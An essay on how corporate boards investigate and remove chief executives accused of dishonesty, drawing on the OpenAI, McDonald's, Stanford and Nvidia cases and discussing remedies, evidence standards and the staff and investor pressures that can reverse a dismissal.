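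An executive can lose the board's trust without breaking any rule. An executive who repeatedly says tests are finished, and mistakenly believes it, isn't lying, but directors can't rely on those statements when making plans. The board should therefore record separate answers to what happened, whether it broke a rule, and whether directors still trust the executive. It should settle the facts first, because directors who have already decided to keep a chief executive will tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in the executive's favor.

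### What "did not mandate removal" leaves open

WilmerHale concluded that the 2023 board had acted within its discretion in dismissing Altman, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This means the directors could either dismiss him or keep him. The same is true in nearly every contested dismissal of a chief executive, so readers can learn little from the quoted phrase about how serious his conduct was.

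The summary that OpenAI published also does not specify what standard WilmerHale used when it found that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal. If WilmerHale meant that no law or contract required the board to dismiss him, the finding means almost nothing, because Delaware law hardly ever forces directors to dismiss anyone. If it meant that a reasonable board could have kept him, the finding is more substantial and favors Altman. Under either reading, dismissing him could have been wise or foolish.

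That sentence does not prove that the lawyers found no lies, though some readers have inferred this because they think lying to a board would require dismissal. The inference has some force, since a law firm that had found a deliberate lie to directors about a serious matter would probably have hesitated to approve the sentence. But boards sometimes keep executives who have told smaller lies, and the sentence is also consistent with evidence that the lawyers found inconclusive.

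Bret Taylor called the problem "a significant breakdown in trust", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. A company can end such a breakdown by replacing either side, and by then OpenAI had replaced most of the directors. The new board's "full confidence" meant that its own members were willing to rely on Altman, but it did not settle whether the old directors had good reason to distrust him.

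A board in a similar position could publish something more informative without adding much length:

> We found that the chief executive gave the Board two inaccurate answers about safety testing, one of them knowingly. This breached the duty of candor. We were free to dismiss the chief executive and decided not to, for the following reasons.

### Remedies and the findings they need

Dismissal and full confidence are the extremes, and a board has several options in between.

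| Remedy | Finding it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Clearance** | The executive's statements were accurate, or the executive never made them | The board treats missing evidence as proof of innocence |
| **Correction of the record** | A statement was wrong or incomplete, whether or not the executive knew | Directors accept a correction as the whole answer to a lie |
| **Closer supervision** | The executive was careless, or the inquiry left a serious doubt | Directors stop checking after a few months |
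| **Split roles** | The problem lies in one area, or the executive controls too much of what directors hear | The executive keeps informal control |
| **Removal** | The directors can no longer rely on the executive, ideally because of a proven falsehood about something important | Staff or investors force the board to reverse it |
| **Recovery of pay** | The executive obtained the pay by deception, or broke a term that lets the company reclaim it | A long lawsuit |

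The board should correct the false statement in almost every case, because directors may still be relying on it to make decisions. The board can also supervise the executive more closely. For example, it can ask the head of safety to present test results directly, without the chief executive in the room, and have a second officer confirm important reports. Supervision works much better against carelessness than deceit, because an executive who wants to hide something can still choose a subject that nobody is checking.

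Splitting roles often means appointing a chair other than the chief executive. OpenAI already does this, so its board would gain more by removing a specific power from the chief executive, such as control over which staff may speak to directors. OpenAI announced a whistleblower hotline and a conflict-of-interest policy alongside the WilmerHale findings. These amount to a mild form of supervision, although the company presented them as general improvements.

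### McDonald's: a sound dismissal on unsound terms

The McDonald's board had enough evidence in 2019 to dismiss Steve Easterbrook, but not enough to decide what to pay him.

Accounts of that eight-day inquiry differ on whether the lawyers searched Easterbrook's phone. Laster, who had to accept the shareholders' factual allegations at that stage of their case, said the lawyers searched neither his email account nor his devices. McDonald's said in its own lawsuit that they had searched his company phone. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *McDonald’s sues former CEO, accusing him of lying and fraud* reported that they had looked only at messages on it. In both accounts, nobody checked the company's servers. The servers still held emails and photographs that Easterbrook had apparently deleted from the phone before the search, according to Bloomberg Law's *McDonald’s Accuses Former CEO of Lying About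 Office Affairs*.

On 3 November 2019 McDonald's signed a separation agreement that treated Easterbrook's dismissal as "without cause". The board had dismissed the company's head of human resources, David Fairhurst, for cause. Shareholders later alleged that the directors had been generous to Easterbrook because they feared "ugly litigation" that would expose their own failures over harassment, as ProgramBusiness' *Judges Nixes Shareholder Claims Against McDonald’s Directors* reported. Laster rejected the claim.

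The second inquiry, in July 2020, did search the email account, and McDonald's sued Easterbrook on 10 August. In the settlement, he returned shares and cash that McDonald's (2021) valued at more than $105 million. This was over twice the company's 2019 estimate for the package, presumably because most of it was in shares and options and the later figure used their current value. He apologized for failing at times to uphold the company's values, but in his published statement he did not admit to lying.

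The board recovered the money at considerable cost. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *McDonald's Clawback Suit Against Former CEO* (2020) pointed to the expense of the lawsuit and of repeatedly investigating the same man. But the SEC (2023) decided not to fine McDonald's over its disclosures, partly because the company had cooperated and won back the pay.

The new evidence changed whether Easterbrook deserved severance, but not whether he should have lost his job. A board that needs to remove an executive quickly can therefore dismiss them now and postpone any settlement until investigators have searched the servers. If the executive will not leave without an agreement, the company can pay in stages and keep the right to reclaim everything if it later finds that the executive deceived the investigators.

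### Stanford: no misconduct, but no longer able to lead

Stanford's trustees investigated their president for much longer and reached a result more complicated than guilt or innocence. In late November 2022 the student newspaper, The Stanford Daily, reported signs of altered images in papers by Marc Tessier-Lavigne, the university's president and a prominent neuroscientist. On 2 December the chair of the trustees, Jerry Yang, appointed a committee of five trustees, including himself. According to Stanford Board of Trustees' *Special Committee* (2022), the trustees took charge because anyone else at the university would ultimately have reported to the president. In the same announcement, Yang said that Tessier-Lavigne had led Stanford "with integrity and honor", which was awkward because Yang was about to help investigate him.

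Felix Baker stepped aside from the committee within days, after The Stanford Daily asked him about his investment firm's $18 million stake in Denali Therapeutics, according to the newspaper's *Conflict of interest leads member of special committee investigating Stanford president* (2022). Tessier-Lavigne had co-founded Denali, a biotechnology company, and held more than $50 million of its stock. Baker had been the only committee member with a background in bioscience.

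The remaining four trustees hired Mark Filip, a former federal judge, and his law firm, Kirkland & Ellis. Filip recruited five scientists from outside Stanford, including a Nobel laureate and a former president of Princeton. The committee let them examine anything they thought relevant and set no fixed deadline. Over about eight months, the investigators reviewed more than 50,000 documents, conducted dozens of interviews and had specialists analyze the images. Tessier-Lavigne stayed in office throughout and met the scientists several times.

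Their 95-page report, which Stanford published on 19 July 2023, covered twelve papers. The scientists found no evidence that Tessier-Lavigne had personally committed research misconduct or had known of anyone else's before publication. They also found that he "was not reckless" in failing to notice others' misconduct, according to the Dallas Express. But for the five papers on which he was a principal author, they found that members of his labs had manipulated data or worked carelessly enough to cause significant flaws.

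The report also criticized how he responded when others pointed out errors. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford president resigns over manipulated research, will retract at least three papers* (2023) quoted the report's conclusion that on several occasions between 2001 and 2021 he "failed to decisively and forthrightly correct mistakes". In 2001, for example, he wrote to a colleague that he would contact the journal *Science* about an error, but he did not.

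Tessier-Lavigne resigned as president effective 31 August but remained a tenured professor. Stanford's trustees accepted the resignation because of the report's "impact on his ability to lead Stanford", according to their *Board of Trustees Statement* (2023), and named an interim president the same day. In a letter published by Stanford University (2023), he wrote that he was "gratified" that the panel had found no fraud or falsification by him.

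The inquiry had gaps. The Stanford Daily's *Sources refused to participate in Stanford investigation of president* (2023) reported that investigators would not guarantee anonymity, so one witness held back details and another refused to talk. Filip said he did not believe this limited his access to sources. The newspaper also found that Yang had received an email in February describing a third alleged case of unreliable data at Tessier-Lavigne's former company lab, which the report did not mention. The Daily broke the original story and had an interest in showing that the inquiry missed something, but it had obtained the email. It also reported that all seven interviewees it spoke to thought the investigators had made a good-faith effort.

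*The Scandal That Shouldn't Be*, by the law firm Cohen Seglias, argued that the press treated Tessier-Lavigne unfairly, since even under a low standard of proof the panel had not found misconduct. It added that scientists in such inquiries never get to confront their accusers. This is a good argument against calling him a fraud but a weaker one for keeping him as president, because a university's leader has to vouch for other people's research, and the panel had found that he repeatedly failed to correct his own. He still had to step down, although his conduct also "did not mandate removal", in WilmerHale's wording.

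### What carries over to an AI company

If the dispute were about whether a model had passed a safety test, an AI company could have outside scientists examine the test data, much as Stanford's outside panel examined images. Their expertise would not help them decide whether an executive had lied about a private conversation.

The evidence at Stanford was also unusually accessible. Anyone could download the papers, and outside researchers found more suspicious images within days. That made it hard for the trustees to clear the president without a careful investigation. Most of what a chief executive tells a board leaves no public trace, so outsiders can't help an AI company's committee in the same way, and the committee faces less pressure to be thorough.

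Recovering pay may not be much use against a founder. Easterbrook had a large package to lose, whereas Altman told senators in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. An executive with a fortune invested in other companies has little reason to fear losing a bonus.

AI companies differ most from the university and McDonald's in what can happen after the board decides. If an AI company's chief executive leaves, employees may lose their savings, and an investor may be able to hire all of them. The university's tenured professors did not stand to lose their savings when the president resigned, and no investor could have hired the whole faculty. McDonald's could replace its chief executive without risking the loss of its restaurants to a competitor.

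### The case against removal on character evidence alone

Directors who hear from senior staff that an executive is dishonest have good reason to seek proof of a particular lie before acting, even if the general accusation seems enough. An executive can explain a specific statement, such as what he said about a test on 12 March, but he can hardly prove that he is generally truthful. Several of Altman's former colleagues have called him dishonest. When Musk's lawyer put the accusations to him, Altman answered that he wasn't aware of some of the specific ones, Wang reported.

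People can also judge an executive well before the evidence is in. In December 2022, before Stanford's investigators reported any findings, users of an anonymous student app voted 738 to 319 that Tessier-Lavigne was a "fraud". The scientific panel later found no evidence that he had committed fraud. Chief executives are especially likely to be judged this way because they regularly refuse requests and reverse decisions, and people who lose an argument may remember a change of mind as a deception.

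American courts share some of this caution. Federal evidence rules generally prohibit using a person's character to prove what they did on a particular occasion, although lawyers may attack a witness's reputation for truthfulness. A board does not have to follow those rules, and there is a serious argument that it shouldn't, because whether directors can rely on an executive depends partly on the executive's character. A careful deceiver may never tell a lie that directors can prove, and if they wait for one, it may be about something dangerous.

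A reasonable compromise is to let character evidence justify an inquiry and closer supervision. Before dismissing an executive for dishonesty, though, the board should check at least one specific statement that the executive made to a director about something that mattered. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes Murati's testimony about the legal department and the safety review, which is specific enough but falls short because Altman was speaking to an officer. Directors who have lost confidence in an executive without such a finding can still dismiss them, but they should give loss of confidence as the reason and not allege dishonesty.

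### Why a justified removal can fail

Even if a board proves that an executive lacked candor, it may not be able to make a removal last. The employees and investors who forced OpenAI to take Altman back in 2023 could have wanted him back even if they doubted his candor. At the time, the company was reportedly arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

Suppose an engineer expects to sell $1 million of shares in such a sale three weeks from now. She thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the chief executive's removal will cancel the sale and leave her shares worth $300,000. The removal costs her an expected 0.4 × $700,000, or $280,000. She has a strong reason to want the removal reversed whatever the committee found, and so do most of her colleagues. If enough of them threaten to leave, the shares of those who stay also lose value, which gives hesitant employees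 a reason to join in.

A dominant investor can make a threat by staff to resign credible. OpenAI reinstated Altman after Microsoft announced that it was offering jobs to all of the company's employees, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Microsoft didn't need to demand anything, because its offer let staff threaten to resign without risking unemployment and left the directors at risk of having no one to run the company's models.

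Altman's relationships with investors added to his leverage. He began seeking money from Microsoft in 2018, and its first $1 billion paid for research that the nonprofit could not afford. Directors may find it hard to use their legal power to dismiss an executive if nobody else knows how to fund the company's computing.

The same pressures could return. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the 2025 restructuring put OpenAI on a path to selling shares to the public, which would give staff another large payout to protect. At a listed company such as Anthropic, employees depend less on a single sale once any initial restrictions on selling have expired, but they can see the share price fall within minutes of an announcement.

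### Preparing for a removal

A board should choose an emergency successor every year, before anyone has complained, so that approaching a candidate doesn't reveal a complaint about the CEO. The directors should ask whether that person would stay for several months if half the staff objected, and should have a second name ready. In 2023, OpenAI's board chose Murati. She was the first person to sign the employees' letter demanding Altman's return, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志.

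Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, had an interim leader ready in November 2026. Its board announced on a Sunday that it would investigate the relationship between its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a technology executive. By Thursday Huang had resigned, and the board had named the finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive and appointed its first chair (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*). Kress had been finance chief since 2013. But *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that there was "no clear successor" for the permanent job. The comparison is limited because Huang resigned and did not try to rally the staff.

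Nvidia gave no reason for Jensen Huang's departure, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026). A board can withhold its reasons when the executive leaves quietly and the press has already covered the story, but this is a poor choice when the executive will dispute the decision. Before voting, the directors should agree on a one-page explanation of what the committee examined, with at least one verified example and the next steps. Each director should be willing to defend it to angry employees. They can negotiate the wording with the executive, but should not sign a joint statement that hides the real reason. A listed American company generally has four business days to report a chief executive's departure to the SEC, so its lawyers should prepare that filing at the same time.

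OpenAI's directors would also need to call the attorneys general of California and Delaware shortly before an announcement, so that the officials hear the findings from the board first and the board can correct anything false the company has told them. If the falsehood concerned safety or charitable assets, the directors should call as soon as they have confirmed it.

Preparing the main investor for a change of chief executive takes longer. Lawyers should check whether the change would let the investor withhold money or computing power. When the company first takes the investment, it can also try to negotiate a promise that the investor will not recruit large numbers of the company's staff during a leadership crisis. A powerful investor may refuse, and any promise would have to be narrow because antitrust law restricts agreements between employers not to hire each other's workers.

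A pending share sale creates a harder problem. Letting the sale close before announcing the removal would calm the staff, but the buyers would be paying for shares without knowing the board was about to dismiss the chief executive, which could amount to fraud. It is better for the board to tell the main buyer in confidence and ask whether it would still go ahead. If the buyer agrees, the board can tell employees so when it announces the removal. If not, the board can postpone the sale and promise to arrange another as soon as it finds a buyer, though it can't guarantee the price.

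These conversations may show that an attempt to remove the executive would fail. The directors might then agree on a departure date some months away, or keep the executive under close supervision while they find a successor and reduce the company's dependence on one investor. They should record that they found removal justified and why they delayed it. Otherwise, later directors may take the executive's continued employment as a sign that the inquiry found nothing wrong.
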